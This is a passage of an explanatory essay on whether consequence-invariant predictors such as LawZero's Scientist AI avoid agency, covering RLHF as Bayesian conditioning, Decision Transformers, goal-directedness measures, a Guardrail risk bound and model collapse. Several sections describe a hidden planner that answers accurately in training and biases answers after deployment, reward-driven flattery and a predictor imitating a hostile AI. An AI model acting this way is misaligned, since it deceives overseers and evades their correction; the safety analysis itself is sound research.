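Haarnoja and colleagues note that a learner can match the success posterior by acting and sampling the real responses, so training can use the actual consequences.

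Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to be zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else. With deterministic dynamics, the divergence from the success posterior meets this requirement, and a learner that reduces the divergence to zero has maximized reward plus entropy. The requirement alone therefore doesn't exclude reward maximization. The safety argument also has to restrict which posterior the system matches, both when developers describe a language model's fine-tuning target as a posterior and when users ask a trained predictor what a successful agent would do.

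## What separates evidence from reward inside a posterior?

The posterior for rain and the posterior given success both come from conditioning a prior on an event. For rain, the event is a record of ten days' weather. In control as inference, the event is success, which nobody has observed when the calculation begins. Ha, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control*, call the variable that represents success "artificial". This suggests a criterion for separating evidence, which records what happened before anyone fixed the training target, from a reward term, which specifies what somebody wants.

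One can test whether a training target depends on reward by changing which outcome is labeled "good", keeping the world and the records the same, and recomputing the target. A farmer who wants dry weather and a farmer who wants rain get the same forecast from the same record, a 1/3 chance of rain. But if a programmer gives dry days a reward of 1, multiplies their probability by e and renormalizes, the chance of rain falls to 0.16. If the programmer rewards rainy days instead, it rises to 0.58, although the weather record is the same.

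A target that changes in this test contains a preference, but not necessarily one about consequences. The classifier's double weight on one class, for example, is a preference unrelated to anything that happens after the answer. A target depends on consequences only if the label is attached to something that follows from the answer, such as a reader's reaction or the result of a match.

### Events in the data, the question and the target

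The proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant relies on the same difference in timing, because no permitted relabelling changes the dataset. Suppose a designer also conditions the target on a future event, "Red wins". A relabelling turns this event into "Blue wins", and the proof fails because the original target gives Red a probability of 1 while the relabelled target gives Red 0.

The same event is harmless as a condition in a user's question. If a user asks how the crowd will behave given that Red wins, the relabelling changes both the question and the answer, so the posterior still passes. Another user can ask the same Predictor about a Blue victory. But a designer who builds "Red wins" into the training target changes the answers to everyone's questions.

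Moving the label also exposes some preferences that the formal condition can miss, such as a reward for concerts selling out, because a designer who wanted empty seats would have built a different target. But this requires knowing which parts of the target came from the designer's wishes, and a formula alone may not show that.

Even true records can reflect a preference if someone chose them for their results. Suppose someone deletes the seven losses from the gambler's record of three payouts in ten presses. A learner who has a uniform prior and assumes the remaining record is complete will put the chance of a payout at 4/5 instead of 1/3. If the editor had kept only the losses, the learner would put it at 1/9. Imitating only successful runs, which Russo describes as conditioning the behavior policy on observed success, involves a similar choice, because the successes are real but someone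 decided to copy them and not the failures.

Bengio and colleagues partly allow for selective records by modeling which statement was selected for each observation. A learner who knows that an editor kept only wins will infer little about the odds from three wins. Without that knowledge, the learner may overestimate the odds, so the criterion for separating evidence from reward has to cover how people chose the records as well as whether the records are true.

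### Language models fine-tuned with a reward

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict existing text, and then fine-tune it to produce text that earns a high reward. Many add a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the objective is

E[ r(x) ] − β × KL(model, base)

Here r(x) is the reward for text x, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

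target(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the success posterior from control as inference, with the base model as the prior and β as the temperature. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to agents that act over many steps.

Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and only the second earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the target gives the rewarded answer a probability of 0.1e² / (0.9 + 0.1e²), or about 45%. Its expected reward is then 0.45 and the penalty is 0.20, which leaves 0.25. Always giving the rewarded answer would raise the reward to 1 but the penalty to 1.15, which leaves −0.15.

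Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. They point out that without the KL penalty, the best model would produce only the text with the highest reward, however varied the base model was. They note that other methods can approximate such posteriors without reinforcement learning. To get a model that never curses, for example, a developer can discard every sample with a curse word and draw again. This sets the probability of those texts to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

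Korbak and colleagues' algebra is right, but what they call evidence comes from assuming that the model is optimal under the reward, which nobody has observed. If the developer moves the reward to the first answer, the second answer's probability falls from 45% to 1.5%. Korbak and colleagues separate defining a target from approximating it. The preference enters when the developer defines the target, so replacing reinforcement learning with filtering doesn't remove it.

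*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reward that comes closer to evidence. Developers would ask people how likely a text is to have some yes-or-no property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Suppose the property is accuracy, and people give the common answer a 0.2 chance of being accurate and the rare one a 0.9 chance. With β = 1, the target is the base model's distribution conditioned on accuracy by Bayes' rule, and the rare answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 1/3. With β = 0.5, it rises to 0.69 because each judgment counts twice. This makes the condition explicit, but the developer still chose accuracy and could have chosen popularity.

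A reward for beauty is harder to interpret because different predictions could earn the same reward. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, the tastes of a particular rater, or a flatterer who wants that rater's approval.

The formula describes the ideal result, which a trained network may not match. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may leave a model that still predicts text, but under some condition. Hubinger and colleagues call this idea the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". They consider it plausible but uncertain, because training might instead turn the machinery for predicting agents into an agent that pursues reward.

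More recent experiments give the hypothesis some support. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that later training narrows down which one the assistant is, with each training example counting as evidence about that character. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests go on to express a wish to harm people. The broader change disappears when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the model learns to write essentially the same code. A character who writes flawed code on request is probably following instructions, whereas one who does it unasked may be malicious.

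Training may update a network on examples as if they were evidence, even when developers picked those examples because they liked them. The update then resembles inference, but its result still depends on the developers' preferences.

### Asking what a successful agent did

A Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs to predict an agent's next action, given the situation and the total reward the run eventually earned. To use it, someone enters a high total and carries out the predicted action. Because its training also covers low totals, a user who wants low scores can enter a low total without retraining the model. The preference for high or low scores is therefore in the user's request.

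The answers can still be bad advice when outcomes depend partly on luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests such models in a game with three actions that the recorded player chose equally often. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. A third of the runs that earned exactly 1 used this gamble, so a model asked for a total of 1 chooses the gamble a third of the time. It averages −0.17, and more data from the same player would not help.

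They also prove when a request of this kind is reliable. The model can consistently reach a goal only if learning that a run reached it tells nothing extra about the environment's luck. A total reward usually fails this condition, since a high total suggests good luck. Their method, ESPER, groups runs so that the group reveals as little as possible about luck, and labels each run with its group's average reward. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average result, the best scores were:

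| Task | Asking for a total reward | Asking for an average reward (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

*Generative Actor Critic* (2025) compares the original kind of request to asking what to do given that one has won the lottery. The answer is to buy the winning ticket again. This inference is correct, but the question is the wrong one for someone choosing what to do.

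The same applies to a pure predictor. In the previous section's gamble, only the risky action could pay 5. If a user asks what a player who won 5 did, an honest predictor answers that the player gambled. A user who wants advice should instead ask for the expected payouts under do(gamble) and do(take the sure payment), which are 0.5 and 1, and then choose. With either question, the user supplies the goal and the predictor's training target stays fixed.

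This separation ends if someone trains the model on its own successful answers, because the preference in the request then becomes part of the model. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) shows that when the result of each action is certain, retraining a model on the actions it chose for a goal is equivalent to conditioning more strongly on the reward. In the two-answer example, one round with β = 1 raises the rewarded answer from 10% to 23%. A second round, starting from the retrained model, raises it to 45%, the same as a single round with β = 0.5.

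Hubinger and colleagues study what happens when the goal in the question is ambitious. They treat a language model as a predictor of what its "cameras", the procedures that collected its training text, would show. A user can therefore ask about a document that looks like a solution to a hard problem, but cannot directly specify that the solution is real. The model has to infer who might have written such a document. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was probably played by people, whereas one in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer.

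Seeing an unlikely success can make a dangerous explanation for it probable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will publish a convincing plan for making advanced AI safe this year, and a 1 in 500 chance that a hidden, hostile AI will publish something that looks like one. If such a plan appears, the probability that the AI wrote it is 2/3. An honest predictor asked to continue the document would then mostly produce its best guess at what the hostile AI would write, even though nobody gave the predictor a hostile goal or changed its training target.

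Hubinger and colleagues think careful questions can reduce this risk, such as asking what people would write in a world without advanced AI. Critics replied online that this is not a full safety plan, because waiting for bigger predictors could be riskier than using smaller fine-tuned models for useful work.

### Active inference and generative flow networks

Active inference, a theory of how brains and other agents behave, treats preferences as prior beliefs. *Active inference* (2019) describes replacing the reward function with beliefs about preferred outcomes, and *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) describes a generative model biased toward valuable observations. Control as inference instead adds a separate success variable, which *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) presents as the main difference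 between the two approaches. Suppose an active inference agent's prior gives a high probability to a warm room, and the thermometer reads cold. An ordinary forecaster would revise its belief, but this agent lights a fire. An agent that preferred the cold would need a different prior. The target therefore contains a preference even without a written reward function, so the label test has to cover priors as well as conditioning events.

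In generative flow networks, which Yoshua Bengio and collaborators introduced in 2021, the quantity called "reward" need not express a preference. These networks learn to build objects step by step so that each object appears with a probability proportional to its reward. If the objects are the dry and wet towns and the reward is prior times likelihood, the network produces "dry" 63% of the time, which is the ordinary posterior probability and doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If the objects are molecules and the reward scores how useful each would be as a drug, the same training method gives a target that includes a preference.

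### Labels from human raters

Human preference labels are the hardest case because developers use the same records as evidence and as a source of reward. When a rater reads two answers and picks one, that choice remains a fact even if the developer wishes the rater had chosen differently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two stages in training on such labels. The first trains a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, so it uses the labels as evidence about people. The second fine-tunes the language model to earn a high reward, which is based on the reward model's predictions.

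Suppose seven of ten raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next rater will prefer the flattering answer is 2/3. A common kind of reward model would then score the flattering answer higher by log 2, or 0.69. If the base model flatters 10% of the time, fine-tuning toward this reward raises the share to 31% with β = 0.5 and to 99% with β = 0.1, although the estimate of what raters prefer is 2/3 in both cases.

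The reward here is the reader's predicted reaction, so the fine-tuned target depends on modelled consequences even if every label came from an old, fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues describe training on human feedback as rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on evaluators' preferences.

The proposal is to store preferences as facts about people. For example, the dataset could include "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" as a fact, but not "Red is the best color." When a source makes a factual claim, the Predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why the source made it.

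Raters' approval can count as evidence about accuracy, with an allowance for bias. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and raters approve of 80% of true statements and 60% of false ones because they enjoy flattery. One approval then raises the probability that the statement is true from 0.50 to only 0.57. If raters approved of true and false statements equally often, approval would leave the probability at 0.50. A reward for approval makes no such correction, so it would still push a model toward whatever raters like.

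Disagreement among raters also matters more when their labels become a reward. Korbak and colleagues cite projects in which raters agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and many came from the United States or Southeast Asia. A predictor of preferences can represent this disagreement by giving different probabilities for different groups of people. To turn the labels into a single reward, a developer has to decide whose preferences count and how much, because the labels don't determine this.

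## Does independence from consequences make a predictor non-agentic?

If a developer trains a predictor toward an ordinary posterior, with no reward in the prior, the records or the target, the correct answers don't depend on the consequences of giving them. LawZero's safety case goes further and concludes that training is very unlikely to give the Predictor preferences of its own. That conclusion would fail if a network could pick up goals from the data, or from the way training works, without any reward for consequences. Independence from consequences could also be a stricter condition than necessary, because people choose many things for their effects and most of those things aren't agents.

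### What counts as an agent

The answer depends partly on the definition of "agentic." Bengio and colleagues (2025) test whether a system is goal-directed by looking for a preference between outcomes, so a chess program counts because it prefers winning to losing. They also argue that holding a goal requires a lasting internal state, which their design lacks.

Kenton and colleagues instead test whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Like the rock, the posterior for rain would not change if reporting it had different effects.

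A forecast that accounts for its own publication is less like the rock. In the concert example, the fixed point depends on how excitable the fans are, so software that searches for fixed points would publish a different number if publishing had a different effect. Taken literally, the short version of Kenton and colleagues' definition counts this software as an agent, even though nothing in it favors a full hall. The software adapts only to keep its forecast equal to the chance of a full hall once the forecast is published.

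MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. For a single choice among n options, a system's score for a given goal is

max over β of E[ log π_β(choice) ] − log(1/n)

Here π_β models something that pursues the goal. It picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), so β sets how closely its choices follow the goal. The score measures how much better the best such model predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

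In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks toward it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse assigns 80% probability to that move, for an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always walks away, because the measure doesn't distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

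The same calculation applies to a classifier, with the correct label in place of the cheese. A two-class classifier that is always right scores 0.69 for the goal of being right. By this measure, an accurate predictor is strongly directed toward accuracy. The safety question is whether it is also directed toward any other goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. A newspaper that forecasts whether concerts will sell out therefore scores zero for the goal of filling halls if nobody reads its forecasts. If people do read them, the score depends on how they react. Suppose the newspaper prints a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 each week, depending on its evidence, and prints each half the time. If printing 0.8 would raise the chance of a sell-out equally every week, the score is still zero, because a newspaper that wanted full halls would have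 just as much reason to print 0.8 in the weeks when this one prints 0.2. If fans react only in the weeks when the evidence points to 0.8, the score is 0.35. The newspaper prints the same figures for the same reasons in both cases, so a positive score can be an accident of how fans react.

| Test of agency | The exact posterior | A predictor trained toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it prefer one outcome to another? (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) | No, if the prior and records contain no preference | Perhaps, through imitation or an accident of training |
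| Would it adapt if its outputs had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | No, unless someone adds data about the new effects | Generally not once frozen, unless it reads about the change in a query |
| Does a goal help to predict its outputs? (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes for accuracy, and for other goals only by coincidence | The same, plus any goal that its errors happen to serve |

### An agent that has only played a game

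A program that learns chess by playing against itself has no contact with the outside world during training. Its best policy depends on how the game responds to its moves. That policy would change if stalemate counted as a win, but not if spectators began to applaud sacrifices. The program is plausibly an agent within the game, although its training is independent of every consequence outside the game.

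Independence from the outside world is therefore not enough to make a system non-agentic. This weakens the argument from isolation that Bengio and colleagues made in 2025. They even allowed reinforcement learning to tune the settings of a training run, because each version's environment would stay inside the computer, but that is also true of the chess program's environment.

This hardly matters for chess, because a chess policy has no use outside the game. But suppose the game is an accurate simulation of a stock market, with simulated traders who react to published forecasts. A policy that learns to influence prices in the simulation could do the same in the real market as soon as it was deployed. The relevant consequences are those the system could cause after deployment, whether they are observed or only simulated during training. The 2026 rule for Scientist AI covers this case because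 it also forbids training signals based on predicted consequences.

Dependence on consequences doesn't always produce an agent either. A plumber may try several rocks and keep the one that stops the leak. The choice depends on results, but the rock still won't adapt to a wider pipe.

The amount of selection also matters. When the company kept the most profitable of its ten forecasters, its choice conveyed at most 3.3 bits of information about what makes money, which is far too little to specify a plan. Reinforcement learning makes a vast number of small adjustments based on results, and together these can specify far more.

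### When someone carries out the predictions

Goals can also come from the training records. Suppose the two-button machine has a lamp. Green means that the risky button pays out with probability 0.6, red means 0.4, and each color shows half the time. An expert presses the risky button on green and the safe one on red, and earns 1.10 per press on average. A developer uses log loss to train a network to predict the expert's choices from records of lamp colors and button presses, without the payouts. If a program then presses whichever button the network predicts, those presses also earn 1.10 on average.

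The network's training target would be the same whatever the machine had paid, as long as the log was the same. But the expert's choices depended on the payouts, and the network copies those choices, so it is exactly as goal-directed as the expert by MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

Kenton and colleagues' test could distinguish the expert from the network. If the owner swaps the meanings of the colors and tells everyone, the expert switches, while the network keeps pressing the risky button on green and earns 0.90. But this difference depends on the log. If the log includes experts who changed their choices after reading a notice about a swap, a good predictor will change its predictions when it reads such a notice, because learning to predict agents well enough includes learning how they adapt.

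Bengio and colleagues accept this point and use it to argue against current language models. People have goals, so a model that learns to continue their writing also learns to continue pursuing their goals, including goals not mentioned in the prompt. They add that such a model need not be limited to human-level ability, because it learns from almost everyone's writing and can run as many cooperating copies.

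One critic of the 2025 paper used a chess example to dispute the distinction between agents and classifiers. The critic argued that a network trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a player, without any internal change, as soon as someone used its labels to choose moves.

Suppose White has three moves, one that checkmates, one that draws and one that loses. An accurate classifier gives them expected scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and code that plays the top-rated move wins the game. Now suppose White announces that it will play the second-rated move instead. The classifier's ratings stay the same, because the moves are as good as before. A system that chose its ratings to win would rate the checkmate second.

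Defenders of the paper argued more generally that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause certain results, and so adjusts them to whatever people plan to do with them. Leaving aside self-fulfilling forecasts, a truthful predictor's answers don't depend on those plans. The chess network, for example, has no preference for White, since the same ratings would help someone who wanted White to lose.

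The reply works for the network alone, but the network and the code together do play to win. The critic thought someone could easily build such a combination by accident, since any reliable link from a predictor's answers to the world might be enough. For example, someone could ask a predictor which program to put in a robot and then install that program.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. A defender described a range of training methods, from rewarding a system for a company's stock price over several years to scoring each answer directly. The risk of a dangerous agent rises with how heavily training weights results, how long it measures them for, and how closely the system interacts with the world. The critic agreed that there was a range but thought the paper divided it too sharply. Another commenter noted that if less agentic methods need more computing power to reach the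 same ability, the extra power might itself make agency more likely. Nobody in the exchange had measured the net effect.

### Recording who said what

LawZero addresses the problem of imitation by changing the Predictor's training data. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues require a label on every record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

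One example is a Flat Earth Society web page that stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 meters per second squared. The record is true because the page did make the claim. The claim itself is a separate hypothesis, which the rest of the data makes very improbable.

Matching the posterior is different from imitating a source. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.001, and a certain source would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. After the source makes the claim, the probability that it is true is about 0.002. A model that imitated this source would make the claim about half the time.

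The same treatment applies to expressions of goals. A language model trained on the sentence "I must not let them switch me off" learns to continue in that voice. The Predictor is supposed to learn that a certain person wrote the sentence and to look for reasons why, such as fear or the plot of a novel. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for a record. When a record contains a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true, so the Predictor gets practice at judging facts even in fields where most of the data is what people have said.

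Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to be favored because they are simpler. If a compound is toxic, that one fact can explain a laboratory's report, a doctor's warning and a newspaper story, whereas a model without the fact needs a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test, and suggest checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They specify what the labeling should achieve but don't yet provide an algorithm for it.

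The labels also leave the Predictor able to imitate. They separate whether a person would say something from whether it is true, so imitation is no longer the default. Bengio and colleagues argue that someone could still recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking the Predictor about the right combinations of statements. That is useful if the Predictor is to match language models in ability, but it also means that a user can ask what a given person would write next and act on the answer.

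### Planning inside the predictor

Even if nobody carries out its predictions, a network might develop goals of its own. Predicting people, companies and armies is hard, and planning is a very general way to solve hard problems, so a network could learn to predict using an internal planner with such goals. During training, the planner would predict accurately because training would otherwise alter or remove it. After deployment, it could bias its answers to serve its goals.

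Critics of this argument reply that gradient descent would have to pass through clumsy planners before it reached a perfect one. In the rain example, if a planner wrongly concludes on one in every 100 training questions that it is already in use, and answers 1/2 instead of 1/3, its average loss rises by about 0.0006. This penalty is small, but it always pushes in the same direction. A gain from steering could offset it if training also rewarded the effects of the answers, but training toward a posterior offers no such gain.

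The counterargument is that the penalty vanishes once the planner can reliably tell training from use, because it then gives the same answers as a harmless network during training. Low training loss can't distinguish the two, but it also can't distinguish a harmless network from one that starts printing random numbers after deployment, and few people expect that to happen. The disagreement is over whether planning is so useful for prediction that training would produce it anyway, and whether such a planner would have aims beyond answering the current question.

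Researchers have begun to look for goals inside language models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave models coding problems made up of several smaller tasks. They found that a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, encodes the task the model will do next. When they transplanted this encoding into a problem in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation in different code. The encoding therefore influences what the model does and isn't tied to particular words.

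*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent on grids, including changed versions of equal difficulty. The agent's internal activity preserved more of the layout and longer-range plans before the agent reasoned about its move, and focused more on the next action afterward. According to the study, repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of goals, which is a problem for any test that relies on behavior alone.

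These results fit the idea that language models represent goals, but they don't show that training on prediction alone creates those representations. To show that, researchers would have to find the same representations in a model with no instruction tuning or reward training, and ideally in one trained on data without human agents. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

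The coding study is relevant to the claim that a goal needs a lasting internal state. Sen Sharma and colleagues discuss an account in which the model keeps re-reading the goal from the task description, compares it with the work so far and does what remains, so the text serves as its memory. A Predictor that starts afresh with each query could do the same if the query contained enough history. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the similar risk that a hidden agent might reconstruct its situation from the question, and they suggested leaving references to the AI out of queries.

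### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, whatever makes it dangerous. They don't try to prove that planners will never form. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Guardrail in the surrounding software withholds any answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of that event too much. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even with the Guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds by more than a chosen overall limit, compared with releasing nothing.

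This definition uses the posterior's probabilities, so it excludes hazards that the data don't reveal, as well as harms from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The argument is about Predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way, over many queries or by large amounts.

The paper then sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every stage of training,

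P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The bound holds because, in each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C times the share at the start, and so at most C × R. The average over the bands can't be larger. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in 1,000. If C is a million instead, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Some finite C always exists when the number of bands is finite, so the argument depends on C being small compared with 1/R.

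| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability is at most C × R | Proved, given C and R |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss (small R) | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share (small C) | Assumed, with invariance as the motivation |
| The exact posterior, behind the Guardrail, stays under the overall limit | Assumed |

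The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a Guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

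Errors in a neural network are seldom independent. If one network in 1,000 had a single flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, that flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, and R could be near 1 in 1,000. The paper's appendix includes a related concession that the rarity can largely disappear if the harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

R is also hard to picture at low loss. It describes the networks a developer would get by repeatedly drawing random weights until a network happened to predict well. The two sides of the previous dispute disagree about whether networks that predict very well tend to contain planners. The bound doesn't settle this, because anyone who believes they do has reason to expect a large R.

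Consequence-invariance removes one obvious reason for a large C, because an invariant training process can't favor a Predictor merely for bringing about one of two equally likely futures. It can still favor Predictors for other properties, such as how well they fit the data or how steeply their loss changes, and these may happen to correlate with danger. For example, a network that models liars well fits human writing better. If the same machinery made coordinated deception more likely, training would raise the share of dangerous Predictors without rewarding any consequence. Bengio and colleagues state that invariance doesn't rule out such correlations, but they expect them to be weak because the number of coordinated errors is tiny compared with the number of possible queries.

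The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't require C to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system ends up safe if the posterior is safe behind the Guardrail. This relies on training converging, and it doesn't cover imperfect Predictors, which include any that can be built in practice.

The simpler result also keeps the last assumption in the table, which could fail if small effects accumulate across releases. Suppose each release raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, which the Guardrail allows. If the effects add up, 1,000 releases raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget for all releases and leave the details to future work.

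Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real network. The paper proposes training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare. Finding none would prove much less, because a random sample of 1,000 networks with no dangerous ones would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a dangerous share above about 0.3%.

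## What happens when a predictor learns from its own outputs?

A posterior is independent of the consequences of a predictor's answers only if those answers stay out of the data, and often they don't. A chatbot conditions on its own earlier sentences whenever it writes the next one, and developers collect training text from a web that already contains the output of older models. These outputs can change what a predictor learns even if nobody scores or selects them.

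### Reading one's own answers as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the prize is always in the box the expert opens. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks each box half the time, as the expert did across the recordings. But its choice then becomes part of the sequence it conditions on, and in the recordings a choice of box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1. The model therefore predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the correct probability is still 1/2.

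Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence because the expert knew the answer, whereas the model's choice was a random draw. Their remedy is to treat whatever the model produced as an intervention, do(a), and whatever came from outside as an observation. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what follows, the two treatments are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

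P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula with do(a) leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The model can then learn from what its action led to, but not from the action itself.

A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three, which lowers its probability of being the best from 20% to 8%. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, so the probability rises to 33%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for a model that treats its actions as evidence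 and three for one that treats them as interventions. Two of the evidence runs stuck mostly to a wrong machine, and in one of them the model played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns. All three intervention runs ended up mostly on the best machine.

The same thing can happen when a language model reads back its own text. It matters less when the conversation already contains what a knowledgeable writer would have known, because the two formulas then give nearly the same answer.

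Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a model to treat its actions correctly. The model acts, the expert then reveals the right action, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The method places a stop-gradient on the model's own action. It resembles DAgger, the expert-labeling method from the driving example, but DAgger corrects errors in unfamiliar situations, while self-delusion can persist even with unlimited data and a perfect fit if the expert knew something that the model can't see. Ortega and colleagues consider the problem open when developers have only old recordings and no expert to ask.

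### Adding the answers to the record

Retraining can make the same mistake permanent. In the town with three rainy days in ten, a forecaster that uses the frequency so far gives rain a probability of 0.3. The forecaster draws an answer at random with that probability of "rain" and adds it to the record as if it were the eleventh day's weather. If the answer is "rain", the forecast rises to 4/11, or about 0.36. Otherwise it falls to 3/11, or about 0.27. The forecaster then draws a twelfth day from the new forecast, and so on.

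Each invented day changes the forecast less than the one before, so the forecast eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The final value has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 3 × 7 / (10² × 11), which is a standard deviation of 0.14. After 990 invented days, someone who treated them as real would estimate the rain rate with a standard deviation of only about 0.014. The forecaster has become more certain with no new information, since it still has only ten days of real weather.

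With a uniform prior, the forecast starts at 1/3 instead and settles on a random value with the same distribution as the posterior for the town's rain rate. In effect, the forecaster draws one hypothesis from its posterior and becomes sure of it. On average, this doubles the squared error of the estimated rain rate compared with keeping the forecast at 1/3. If the forecaster treated the invented days as interventions, it would not count them as evidence about the weather, and the forecast would stay at 1/3.

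Discarding the old record is worse. Suppose that in each round the forecaster draws ten new days and keeps only those. Eventually a round has either no rain or rain every day, and the forecast can't change after that. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every run of this kind ends at 0 or 1. When the forecast starts at 0.3, 70% of runs end at 0 and 30% at 1. With ten days per round, more than 98% of runs reach 0 or 1 within 50 rounds.

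A normal distribution also narrows when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Suppose a program fits one to 100 measurements by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the data most probable. It then draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, refits, and repeats. Maximum likelihood measures spread around the sample's own mean, so on average the fitted variance is 99/100 of the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original. A few runs that keep much more variance raise that average, and half of all runs keep less than about 13%. The fitted mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

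Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in each round, so the average variance across runs stays constant. But Suresh and colleagues show that the variance in each individual run still shrinks to zero. The average stays constant only because ever fewer runs have ever larger variances. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that individual runs are what matter for language models, since developers can't afford to train many sequences of models and average the results.

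### Model collapse in trained networks

Researchers call the general phenomenon model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and used the continuations to fine-tune the next model. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real test articles rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

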